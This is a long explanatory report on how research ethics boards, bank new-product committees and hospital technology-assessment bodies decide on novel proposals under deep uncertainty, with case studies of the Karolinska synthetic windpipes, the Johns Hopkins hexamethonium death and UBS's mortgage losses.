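# How internal approval committees decide on new technology when the risks are unknown

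## What approval committees are and why new technology is hard for them

An approval committee is a standing group, inside an organisation or hired by it, that must give its consent or advice before something new goes ahead. Universities use them for research on people, banks for new financial products, and hospitals for new devices and procedures. The applicant is the person or unit that wants approval, such as an investigator with a study plan, a trading desk, or a surgeon who wants a new machine. AI companies now run similar committees to decide whether to release a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

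The committees in universities, banks and hospitals are decades older, and researchers have had time to study them. Although they are all called approval committees, their powers differ. A research ethics board can stop a study even if the university's president wants it, while a hospital's assessment committee can usually only advise the chief executive against a purchase.

### Research ethics boards

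Americans call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB; the usual name elsewhere is research ethics committee. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, traces the present American system to a scandal over a syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began following hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the disease's natural course. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any organisation applying for federal health money for research on people to set up a board. A commission created by the Act set out ethical principles in the Belmont Report of 1979. In 1991 federal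 agencies adopted a joint regulation, the Common Rule, which still governs the boards in a revised form.

The *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the current wording published by the Department of Health and Human Services, requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one outsider with no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. The text does not bar one person from filling both the non-scientist and outsider seats. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but must otherwise stay out of the review. For a full review, a majority of the members must be present, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a board of five, two votes can therefore approve a study if only three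 members attend.

Institutions choose the members of their own review boards. Under the University of Tampa's rule, *E. IRB Composition*, the provost chooses them after consulting the executive council of the faculty senate. The university also pays for the staff and rooms a university board uses, and the board judges research that the university wants done. Other boards, called "independent" IRBs, are businesses that belong to no research institution and earn their revenue from reviews. GAO found that their share of research on certain investigational drugs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. Private equity firms have invested in them. Some policymakers worry that boards that earn their revenue from reviews will put the number of reviews ahead of their quality. University boards are still the most common type among the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States.

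An IRB has strong formal powers. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse, and it can later suspend or end its approval if the investigator breaks its conditions or if subjects come to unexpected serious harm. Officials of the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not allow one to go ahead without the board's approval.

### New-product committees in banks

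The bank committee exists for an organisational reason, not because of a similar founding scandal. The desk that invents a product expects to earn money from it, while other departments will have to settle the trades, book them, check that they are legal and bear the consequences if they go wrong. A new-product committee has those departments review the proposal before the first sale. US supervisors have long treated this as ordinary prudence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, presented its guidance *Risk Management of New, Expanded, or Modified Bank Products and Services* (2004) as a reminder of a process that banks should follow. Its replacement, *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017), lists losses, system failures, legal breaches and lawsuits as possible results of approving a product first and thinking about controls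 afterwards.

In the United States, the committee is optional. Banks should do due diligence and obtain approvals before they start a new activity, but the OCC says only that a bank "may consider" an independent risk committee, depending on its size and complexity. Members would come from the business units and, as needed, from legal, information technology, information security, audit, risk management and compliance. The European Union's written guidelines from 2021 go further. According to *New products and significant changes*, a page from the National Bank of Belgium, a bank should have a well-documented approval policy for new products, and its governing body should approve that policy. The EBA, the EU authority that issues these guidelines, published a revised version in autumn 2026, partly to simplify them.

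Management normally picks the members of a new-product committee, and the bank pays their salaries. The OCC does not require any member to be an outsider or a layperson. Whether the committee can forbid anything depends on the bank's own rules. Some banks may let the compliance officer alone block a launch, while others may treat the whole meeting as consultation. The board of directors carries the final responsibility in either case, and the OCC's guidance has no equivalent of the rule that stops university officials from overriding an IRB. Outside oversight comes instead from the OCC as the bank's supervisor, which says managers should talk to their examiners before they develop an activity that departs substantially from the existing business plan.

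### Hospital technology assessment

Health technology assessment is the structured review of whether a device, drug, procedure or piece of software is worth adopting. National agencies do much of this work, and they consider the benefit to a whole country. A hospital manager has narrower concerns, such as whether the technology fits this year's budget and whether anyone on the staff can run it. Researchers on AdHopHTA, an EU project on assessment inside hospitals, found that hospital managers cared more about the effect on their own budget than about cost-effectiveness for society, and that they wanted strategic information which national assessments did not provide, according to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Distrust of salesmen was another reason for hospitals to do their own assessments. *Effects and repercussions of local/hospital-based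 health technology assessment (HTA)* (Gagnon, Desmartis and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review of 18 studies, includes one from a US teaching hospital where assessment let managers and engineers stop taking manufacturers' information for granted.

Gagnon and colleagues use a classification, drawn up by specialists in 2008, that divides hospital assessment into four forms. In the "ambassador" model, respected clinicians promote the findings of assessments among their colleagues but do not rule on proposals. A "mini-HTA" is a short questionnaire about the technology, the patients, the organisation and the money, which a single professional usually fills in for whoever will decide. An internal committee is a group of hospital employees from several disciplines, often assembled for one case, that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The most elaborate form is a unit of specialists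 who write assessments full-time. Only the internal committee is an approval committee in the ordinary sense, though a unit's report can play the same part in a decision.

Even the specialist units are small. *The potential of the hospital-based Health Technology Assessment* (Di Bidino, Lipska and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 41 hospitals and supporting institutions that assess health technology. Units with full-time permanent staff typically had three such employees. Clinicians took part in 78 percent of the units, health economists in 63 percent and patient representatives in 12 percent. Only 37 percent had their own budget.

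Almost all of these bodies only advise. In 68 percent of the surveyed hospitals, the chief executive usually made the final decision, and in 61 percent no rule required the hospital to carry out an assessment. In contrast, the unit heads interviewed by the AdHopHTA researchers said their involvement was almost always mandatory, although their results were only advisory. There were only seven interviews, six of them inside the project's own partnership, so the survey is probably the better guide to ordinary hospitals, even though its respondents also volunteered. Some committees do have the power to decide. In a 2003 survey of 19 hospitals in the western United States, which Gagnon and colleagues summarise, 28 percent of the committees were directly responsible for approval, which can only be a handful of hospitals.

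Advice can still influence policy. At the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal, 45 of the 63 recommendations that the assessment unit made between 2004 and 2011 became hospital policy. The rest most often failed because nobody had identified an administrator to carry them out.

### Risk, uncertainty and the first of a kind

All of these committees find proposals easiest to judge when they resemble earlier ones. The economist Frank Knight explained why in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases where people can calculate the odds, either from how something is built, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly how many, so he can count the loss as a business cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike others to belong to any such record, where any odds people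 give are opinions.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes widened the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation book on long-term policy. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. Because the definition includes disagreement, a committee can face deep uncertainty even when each member feels quite sure of the answer, if their answers differ.

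Suppose that a hospital's surgeons have removed 3,000 gallbladders and that 15 of the patients suffered a serious injury. The next patient faces a risk of about 1 in 200, which a committee can weigh against the benefit. Now suppose a physician asks the hospital to buy the first machine that breaks up gallstones with shock waves from outside the body. There are no past patients to count. The committee could use the injury rate from gallbladder surgery or from shock-wave treatment of kidney stones, but the two rates would differ, and counting past cases can't show which one applies to the new machine.

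A trial run reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If 30 patients go through the machine without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be almost 10 percent. (As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases with no harm, the upper limit of the rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*.) To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 patients without a serious injury. These figures hold only if later patients resemble the early ones and the doctors are looking for the right harm. If the stones tend to grow back after two years, a month of follow-up will miss it, however many patients are treated.

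A major US teaching hospital faced this choice and bought the shock-wave machine after a task force made up only of physicians assessed it. The purchase was later described as "an engineering disaster", according to the 1995 case study that Gagnon and colleagues summarise. The physicians were too optimistic about thin published data, so uncertainty was part of the problem. But the task force's mandate was also too narrow to include comparing the machine with alternative treatments, and the decision-makers lacked the expertise to judge whether it was feasible or profitable. A better committee could have fixed those last two faults without knowing more about the future.

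### False approval and false refusal

A committee can err by approving something harmful (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying something beneficial (a false refusal). According to CORDIS, European hospitals make both errors, since some valuable innovations never reach patients while technologies with no added value do.

False approvals tend to come to light because what was approved exists and can be examined, the people affected can be identified and sometimes sue, and the minutes show who voted for it. Discovery can still take a long time, as with the Tuskegee study, which ran for forty years before a journalist's report ended it. A refusal prevents the committee from gathering the evidence that could prove it wrong. If it rejects a medical device, nobody knows which patients the device would have helped, including the patients themselves. A committee can therefore learn how often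 its approvals turn out badly but almost nothing about its refusals. If it tightens its standards after each visible failure, it has no comparable evidence to show when it has become too strict.

Attempts to measure how well committees decide also tend to miss the harm of refusing good technology. In a test reported in 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device and sent a study of it to three independent IRBs, one of which approved it. The test worked because the investigators knew the device was fake. To catch a wrong refusal the same way, they would have needed a new treatment that they already knew to be good. At McGill, evaluators of the assessment unit estimated that it saved about 9.8 million Canadian dollars over eight years, assuming the hospital would have adopted each technology had the unit not advised against it. That figure counts only money not spent and leaves out patients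 who might have done better with a technology the hospital turned down.

The Common Rule includes some safeguards against wrongly refusing a study, which is the less visible error. A single experienced reviewer may approve a low-risk study in an expedited review, but only the full board can refuse one, and HHS requires a refusing board to give written reasons and let the investigator respond. When the agencies revised the rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), they promised better protection for subjects and less "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". Investigators can see delay and complain about it. A mistaken refusal usually becomes apparent only when another institution approves the same thing and it works, which may take years for a first-of-its-kind proposal.

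## What counts as new, and how proposals escape review

An organisation needs a trigger, a rule for which proposals must go to the committee. Most triggers rest on a definition, such as a university's definition of research, a bank's definition of a new product, or a hospital's definition of a major purchase, which is often based on price. The applicant is usually the first to apply the definition and has the most to gain from deciding that the proposal falls outside it.

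### When a study needs a review board

Whether a project needs approval from an American review board depends on whether it counts as "research". The Common Rule, as Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* reproduces it, defines research as a "systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The revised rule excludes certain activities in four categories: scholarly and journalistic work, public health surveillance, information gathering by criminal justice agencies, and national security operations.

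Whether an activity counts as research depends on its purpose. Suppose a doctor gives fifty patients an unusually high dose of a drug because she believes it will help them. She is treating them and doesn't have to tell a research board. She would need approval first if she gave the same patients the same dose to learn whether it works for people in general, because that is research, even though the risk to them is the same.

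Whether federal rules apply also depends on who funds the research. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for studies of drugs and devices. Privately funded research on a new surgical technique may fall under neither, and GAO gives it as an example of work outside the federal requirements.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) sets out three routes for research that does fall under the rule. Exempt research, such as many anonymous surveys of adults, needs little or no review by the board. Expedited review is for minor changes to a study the board has already approved and for certain studies of no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. The list of procedures that qualify for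 expedited review dates from 1998 and still appears in *45 CFR 46*, HHS's index of current regulations. Research that fits neither category goes to the full board.

The Common Rule does not specify who must decide that a study is exempt. HHS advises institutions not to let investigators make that decision about their own studies, but the advice is not binding.

Innovative treatment is the hardest case. The Belmont Report described medical practice as work done solely to benefit an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It acknowledged that practice and research are hard to separate, "partly because both often occur together", as Sethi (2019) points out in *Regulating for uncertainty*. It also said that a departure from standard practice is not research merely because it is new. Radically new procedures should be formally studied early on, according to the report, and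 committees of medical practitioners should insist on it. The Common Rule contains no such requirement, so a surgeon who invents an operation and intends only to help the patient can still be considered to be providing treatment rather than doing research.

Other labels are available. A British law of 2016 defines innovative treatment as "a departure from the existing range of accepted medical treatments". Compassionate use programmes give unproven products to people with life-threatening illnesses, typically when no treatment exists and the patient cannot join a trial. According to Sethi, the choice of label affects who oversees the work, who may be liable and what evidence the doctor must collect.

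### How banks define a new product

Banks have a broader trigger, at least on paper. The OCC's 2017 guidance covers three kinds of activity. A new product is one the bank offers for the first time or brings back after a substantial period. A modified product differs substantially from an existing one in "nature, terms, purpose, scale, or use", in a way that substantially alters its risks. An expanded product is an existing one the bank takes to different customers, markets, venues or delivery channels.

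The OCC's 2004 guidance described modifications as changes in a product's terms or nature, such as a significant change in underwriting standards. The 2017 wording includes "scale", so a product can become a modified product just by growing, even if its contract stays the same. The OCC gives no figure for "substantial" growth, so someone still has to judge when a product has reached it.

According to the NBB's summary, the 2021 European guidelines cover new markets, products and services, significant changes to existing ones, and exceptional transactions. A single unusual deal can therefore fall under the guidelines even when the product is familiar. The guidelines let each bank define "new product" and "significant change" in its own approval policy. A bank knows its business better than a regulator does, but it can also define these terms narrowly to reduce the number of reviews.

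Neither authority appears to have changed its basic trigger since. The OCC removed references to reputation risk from its guidance in March 2025 but did not change the three definitions. In Europe, the EBA (2025) consulted on revised guidelines from August to November 2025, and in July 2026 it still expected to finish them by the end of the year. The proposed changes mainly concerned the documented duties of senior managers, branches of non-EU banks, and digital resilience. *Guidelines on internal governance*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, also mentions more emphasis on controls for new financial products, but it does not mention a new definition of such products.

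### Price as a trigger in hospitals

Many hospitals send a purchase to a committee when it costs more than a set amount. The rule is easy to apply because prices are hard to dispute, and it suits managers who care most about their own budget. But price is a poor measure of how much is unknown. With a limit of $250,000, the committee would review a replacement for a scanner that staff have used for ten years, but not a $3,000 implant that no surgeon has ever put in a patient.

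Hospitals can also find new uses for equipment they already own. A hospital may buy a surgical robot for prostate operations after a full assessment, and its surgeons may later start using it for mastectomies. The new use requires no purchase, so a rule based on price does not trigger a review. In 2019, when hospitals had already owned surgical robots for years, the FDA warned that the safety and effectiveness of using them for mastectomy had not been established.

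Software widens the gap because the vendor can add a feature after the sale. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, included a sepsis warning tool in its software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital with the software could switch the tool on without buying another system. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that the tool at the University of Michigan's hospital had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

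### The synthetic windpipes at Karolinska

The best-documented escape from review involved a surgical procedure, not a purchase from a vendor. Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon already famous for transplanting a specially prepared windpipe from a dead donor, joined Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm at the end of 2010. He was also a visiting professor at Karolinska Institutet (KI), the medical university that works closely with the hospital. In June 2011 he became the first surgeon to give a patient a synthetic windpipe seeded with bone marrow cells.

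Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), the summary of an inquiry commissioned by the hospital's director, describes what happened to the patients. The first was a 36-year-old man with a rare cancer of the windpipe. American specialists had concluded that he had no treatment left. He recovered well enough to finish a doctorate in 2012, but infections kept returning and he died about two and a half years after the operation. The autopsy found that the implant had come loose and that no cancer remained. The second patient, a 30-year-old American who also had cancer, received his implant in November 2011 and died suddenly the following March. Apparently nobody did an autopsy.

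The third was a 22-year-old Turkish woman whose windpipe was severely damaged during an operation to stop her hands sweating. Macchiarini gave her a synthetic windpipe in 2012 and a second one in 2013, when the first began to collapse. She was still in hospital when the inquiry reported in August 2016. All three patients have since died, according to SowetanLIVE's *Italian surgeon found guilty in Sweden over patients' deaths* (2023). The BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini* reported that by 2016 nine people, including those operated on in other countries, had received the treatment and seven of them had died.

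The hospital classed the operations as compassionate use, meaning care for severely ill people who had run out of alternatives. On that view they were not research, so Swedish law did not require approval from an ethics review board, and the hospital had none. It also had no permit from the Swedish Medical Products Agency for the combination of a synthetic windpipe, prepared cells and drugs that the agency had not approved for this purpose. Staff had dealt with the authorities informally, mostly by telephone. Nobody did a risk analysis before the operations or followed up the results systematically.

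The operations on the first two patients received some internal review. Doctors from several specialties met beforehand and supported going ahead. But Region Stockholm's inquiry found that these meetings lacked important expertise and did not discuss the scientific basis for the transplants or the risks to the patients. The meetings also made it less clear who was responsible. No such meeting took place before either of the third patient's transplants.

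The inquiry, led by the physician Kjell Asplund, rejected the hospital's classification. Swedish law on ethical review also covers development work with a scientific basis, and a humanitarian motive does not remove the need for review. All three patients were seriously ill, but none had faced an immediate threat to life. No one had published results from testing the same combination of material, cells and growth-stimulating drugs in whole animals. The inquiry judged that it was too early even for a proper study on humans, and that an ethics board would very probably have refused one. It called the lack of ethics review "of crucial importance to the course of events".

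That last judgement is plausible but can't be tested. The investigators tried to rely only on what people knew at the time, but they already knew the outcome. A board might also have found the patients' situation as persuasive as the hospital did. *3D Bioprinting and the Future of Surgery* describes how an earlier team won ethical approval for an engineered windpipe, made from a dead donor's windpipe, largely by presenting it as the patient's last chance. Still, a board would have had to read the animal evidence and the consent form, and the inquiry thought the form the first patient signed was too poor for any board to pass.

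A second inquiry, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), examined the university. It placed the main responsibility for the operations on the hospital, where the decisions were made, but found that KI shared some of it. The two institutions wanted an almost "seamless" collaboration, which left it unclear which of them had to make sure that the permits existed. KI had also listed the transplants as research successes when it evaluated its use of research funds, even though they had been classed as treatment for the purposes of ethics review.

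The criminal courts took longer. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm in one of the three cases and gave him a suspended sentence. The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) found him guilty of gross assault in all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. It accepted that he had hoped his method would work, but found that he had understood the risks and been indifferent to them. It found no emergency in the first two cases, and judged the third operation indefensible even though there had been one.

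### Relabelling, splitting and growth

Karolinska avoided review mainly by relabelling, which means describing a proposal as something the review trigger does not cover, without necessarily changing the work. Applicants can do this honestly. Many of the doctors probably did think of the operations as a last attempt to help, and Asplund's inquiry accepted that the operations had a large humanitarian element. Relabelling is easiest where the definition depends on intention, as it does for research, because outsiders cannot easily check what a surgeon intends.

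In splitting, the applicant makes a large change in steps that are each too small to need a full review. Suppose a bank reviews any change that raises the expected loss on a product by more than 10 percent. Ten successive changes of 8 percent each would all stay below the limit, but together they would more than double the expected loss (1.08 multiplied by itself ten times is about 2.16). This can happen without anyone planning it whenever staff compare each version with the one before it, so the obvious remedy is to compare it with the last version that the committee approved. The problem is worse for products that change often, including AI models, whose makers set their own rules about which versions need a new assessment.

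Research boards face a version of this problem when they use the expedited route for minor changes. Surgeons at Karolinska used three synthetic materials in four transplants, partly because earlier ones were too stiff or hard to sew. If a board had been supervising the work, someone would have had to ask whether a new material was a minor change. Asplund's inquiry took the changes as a sign that the team knew too little about the materials to put them in patients.

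The third route is growth after approval. A committee approves a small activity, which then expands until the original judgement no longer fits. The portfolio behind JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss began small and grew enormously. In *Seeking approval*, an article published after the financial crisis in the trade publication Risk.net, Pennington argued that banks should re-examine maturing products as well as new ones, in case their risks had changed. The OCC's reference to scale has the same purpose, but it works only if someone monitors the volume and has a figure at which to stop.

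The Karolinska operations also grew into a programme with the second and third patients, even if the first operation was a justified emergency measure. Heckscher and colleagues wrote that KI's duty to check the rules began when it became obvious that more operations would follow. By then the first patient's progress was the best evidence available, and the hospital did not gather enough of it before operating on the other two.

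American rules on experimental drugs and devices include a safeguard against emergency exceptions becoming routine. In a life-threatening emergency, a doctor may use an unapproved product without prior approval from a review board, but must report the use to the board within five working days. Any later use of the product at the same institution needs review in advance.

### What a wider trigger costs

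Reviewing more proposals is the simplest way to address all three routes, but committees have limited time. A committee that spends half an hour on each of ten proposals a month has five hours of work. If a wider trigger for review brings it forty proposals, it must find another fifteen hours, cut each discussion to seven and a half minutes, or let thirty proposals a month pile up. Hospital assessment units typically have about three full-time staff and could not take on that much extra work.

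Delay also harms people. Sethi notes that difficulty finding the right ethics approval for experimental vaccines caused substantial delays during the Ebola epidemic. A dispute in Michigan shows that the definition of research can be applied too broadly. Intensive care units there had adopted a short checklist of steps, such as hand-washing, to prevent infections from catheters, and infections had fallen sharply. In 2007 the federal office that supervises review boards objected that the project was research, because its leaders at Johns Hopkins University were collecting data and publishing the results, and that it had not been properly reviewed. The dispute interrupted the work before the office changed its position early the next year.

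Sethi quotes Kass and others, who argue that the present line for requiring review overprotects some patients and underprotects others. A study that only observes patients may need ethical review beforehand, while an emergency surgical team may need none to try a procedure it has rarely or never performed. Moving the line outwards would bring more of the harmless studies under review along with the dangerous operations.

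Basing the review requirement on how far a proposal departs from established practice would be more useful than broadening the definition of research, and probably less work. Operations never before performed on a human are rare, and reviewing every synthetic windpipe transplant at Karolinska would have added four cases in about two years. Region Stockholm's inquiry recommended something close to this: a review of the scientific evidence, a risk analysis and systematic follow-up whenever the hospital introduces a new method, with as little room as possible for individual employees to start one without external review. Smaller departures could go through a short screening, as low-risk studies already do at research boards, provided someone other than the applicant does it.

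But a better definition would not have been enough at Karolinska. In 2016, after two of the patients had died and the third had spent years in hospital, the hospital and KI still maintained that the transplants had not been clinical research. An institution already committed to a project is badly placed to rule on whether the project needs review, so someone outside the institution has to be able to make that decision.

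## What committees check and where their evidence comes from

A committee reviewing a proposal needs a list of questions and evidence to answer them. Regulators and health agencies have published such lists in all three fields. Most of the evidence comes from the applicant, who knows the proposal best and wants it approved.

### Three checklists

An American review board may approve only studies that meet every criterion on a short list. The Justice Department's version is in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. Investigators must minimise the risks to subjects, and those risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The list gives no figure for how much risk is reasonable. Investigators must also select subjects equitably, obtain and document informed consent, and provide extra safeguards for vulnerable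 people such as children and prisoners. Where appropriate, the plan must protect subjects' privacy and include monitoring of the data to keep them safe.

Under the US Common Rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. If psychologists want to test which messages change how people vote, the board weighs the risk to the volunteers but not what a political campaign might do with the results. This stops members from blocking a study because they dislike its likely findings, but it also means that nobody on the board has to consider what could be the study's most serious consequence.

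The European guidelines of 2021 give banks a more practical list. Before a bank starts a new activity, it should settle whether the activity is legal, how to price it and account for it, and how it will affect the bank's risks, capital and profits. The bank should also have the staff, systems and expertise to run the product and monitor its risks. *The New Product Approval Process*, a chapter from a book on operational risk, explains that expertise matters because innovation can open a knowledge gap between the front office, which trades or lends, and the staff who control the risks. Closing the gap costs money, because everyone involved has to learn what the product means for their work.

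In 2005, Denmark's national assessment centre published a mini-HTA questionnaire for hospitals with 26 questions. Applicants have to describe how the proposal differs from current practice, the strength of the published evidence, the side effects, any training staff will need, the effects on other departments, and the cost per patient. The AdHopHTA researchers later based their own template on the broader set of subjects that European national agencies assess, including ethics, law and social effects, and added the hospital's strategy. According to CORDIS, however, hospital managers valued information on clinical evidence, costs, safety and organisation most, and considered ethical and legal information irrelevant.

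| Subject | Research ethics board | Bank committee | Hospital assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Risks to the study's subjects | Risks to the bank | Side effects and safety for patients |
| Benefit | Help to subjects, value of the knowledge | Profit | Better results than current treatment |
| Money | Not a criterion | Pricing, accounting, capital | Start-up costs, cost per patient, hospital budget |
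| Staff and systems | Only as they affect subjects' safety | People, tools and expertise in every department | Training, space, effect on other departments |
| Rights of those affected | Consent, fair selection, privacy | Compliance with the law | Ethical and social effects, which managers often ignore |

The bank's list mainly covers harm to the bank itself, and it covers harm to customers largely through legal requirements. A research board can miss harm to its own institution, for example by approving a study that the institution can't afford.

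### What research boards discuss

A committee may not discuss every criterion in its rules. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading American academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. For each of the 104 studies reviewed, the researchers noted which relevant criteria the application had not adequately addressed, then checked the transcript to see whether the board had raised them. A board could therefore get a perfect score without discussing criteria the application had already dealt with.

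| Criterion | Reviews in which it needed discussion | Reviews in which the board never raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 (13%) |
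| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

Boards questioned or requested changes to the consent arrangements in 88 percent of the reviews, but compared risks with benefits in only 43 percent of the reviews that called for it. In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said boards often took the benefit for granted because they assumed research was a good thing. He described the discussions as thoughtful and serious but not always complete.

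These figures count mentions, so they don't show how much time went to each subject. One board member who heard about the results said that members "spend all of our time fussing about the wording" of the form, according to Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*. That is understandable, because any careful reader can improve a consent form, but judging whether a kidney drug is too dangerous takes a specialist. Lidz doubted that even a cardiologist would know enough. The Common Rule also lists what a consent form must contain but offers only general wording on whether risks are reasonable.

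*Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on measuring the quality of boards, points out that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a proposal is conventional. Lidz and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting only the gaps in each application, but they had to judge what counted as a gap. Staff may also have settled some points before the meeting. The sample was small and is now old. Still, the emphasis on consent is probably real, since *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* also mentions studies in which consent received much more consideration than other criteria.

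Boards get little help with judging a study's science. In *Flying Blind* (2024), Shum, Hey and colleagues searched the manuals, templates and checklists of boards at 35 American non-profit institutions for words connected with good study design, and counted a topic as covered if a relevant word appeared at all. By that generous test, 97 percent of the materials covered the treatment's risks, but only 53 percent covered ways to reduce bias, such as not telling patients which treatment they are getting. Only 10 percent covered confounders, which are other differences between groups of patients that could explain the result. Study design matters for safety too, because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing reliable knowledge.

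Some institutions have people outside the review board check the science. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, a policy updated in August 2026, adds the note "as confirmed by responsible officials" to its criterion on sound research design. This division of work is sensible if those officials have the expertise and no stake in the study, but it means the board relies on their judgment.

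### The hexamethonium study at Johns Hopkins

A death in 2001 showed what can happen when that trust goes too far. Alkis Togias, an asthma researcher at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, planned to study how deep breaths protect healthy people from asthma attacks by having volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a drug doctors had used to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. The FDA no longer approved the drug for any use in humans and had never approved it for inhalation.

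As evidence of safety, Togias cited four published reports in which 20 people had inhaled the drug without apparent harm. Even if all 20 had been fine, the true rate of harm could have been as high as 14 percent. In fact, two volunteers had become ill, one seriously, in Togias's main evidence, a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers left this out of their paper, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*.

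His literature search also had a gap. He used PubMed, a database of medical papers that then went back only to 1966, according to Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death*. Doctors had published warnings about lung damage in the 1950s. But the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2001) found that routine database and internet searches would have revealed the link between hexamethonium and lung damage, as would recent textbooks on lung disease.

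The board at the university's Bayview hospital did not do its own search, ask for data on how toxic the inhaled drug was in animals, or get enough information about the purity of the supply. Togias had bought the drug from a chemical company, and its label restricted it to laboratory use. The board learned about the label only after the third volunteer was in hospital.

Some members did ask good questions. Inspectors from the FDA (2001) found that two had asked in writing about the drug's status under the agency's rules for experimental drugs. A third asked when the manufacturer had made the drug and how anyone would check the strength of an old batch, and a fourth asked why Togias had chosen that dose. The inspectors found no record that anyone sent him these questions. A subcommittee did most of the board's reviewing, and the full board then held a single vote at the end of the meeting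 to approve whatever the subcommittee had passed.

The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. Togias thought it was a cold and did not report it promptly. He gave the drug to more volunteers before the symptoms had cleared. The third volunteer was Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at the university's asthma centre. Her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June 2001, about a month after joining the study.

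Hopkins officials said the board had relied on information from Togias, whom it knew to be an experienced investigator. Togias's lawyer said his client had relied on the board to tell him whether he needed the FDA's permission.

Even the consent form, the document boards examine most closely, was badly wrong. It called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage. Relias Media's *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* reports that the university at first said its board had considered the "lengthy consent form" adequate for the known risks. The university's own investigators later concluded that the board should not have approved the form. The main problem was that the board did not know about the risk, so it could not make sure the form mentioned it.

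The obvious remedy was to have someone other than the applicant look for the evidence. *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* reports that Hopkins planned a policy on independent reviews, including database searches. Robinson and Gehle (2005), in *Medical research and the Institutional Review Board*, describe how their organisation brought librarians into the review of evidence for clinical trials. A librarian's search costs little compared with most safety measures, and it would probably have been enough in this case.

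### Ratings and risk measures at UBS

Large banks employ risk controllers to question what traders tell them. UBS, the Swiss bank, had a department of them and still lost $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments by the end of 2007. *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008), the bank's summary of a longer report to its Swiss supervisor, explains how the losses happened.

About two-thirds of the losses came from a desk that dealt in collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The desk bought bonds backed by home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit, then pooled the bonds and divided the pool into slices. The riskiest slice would take the first losses, and the safest, which traders called "super senior", would lose money only after the other slices had lost all their value. Rating agencies gave the super senior slice their top grade. UBS sold many of the riskier slices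 but kept large amounts of the super senior ones, which paid slightly more than it cost the bank to borrow.

The desk insured many of these holdings against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Past prices suggested that losses would never exceed that, so UBS treated the holdings as fully hedged. They therefore added almost nothing to the bank's value at risk, a standard estimate of how much a bank could lose in all but the worst cases. The estimate is based on past price movements, and UBS used five years of data, a period in which American house prices had mostly been rising.

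Suppose the desk held $1 billion of super senior slices and had insured the first 2 percent. The insurance would cover $20 million. If the slices lost 30 percent of their value, UBS would lose $280 million on a position that its risk reports had shown as almost riskless.

The risk controllers relied on the top rating and did not examine the mortgages underneath the slices. Their measures left out basic facts such as how many borrowers were defaulting and how large the loans were compared with the value of the houses. The ratings came from outside agencies, but the bank that put a CDO together usually paid those agencies to rate it. The price history also lacked independence, because it came from the same boom that had made the product attractive.

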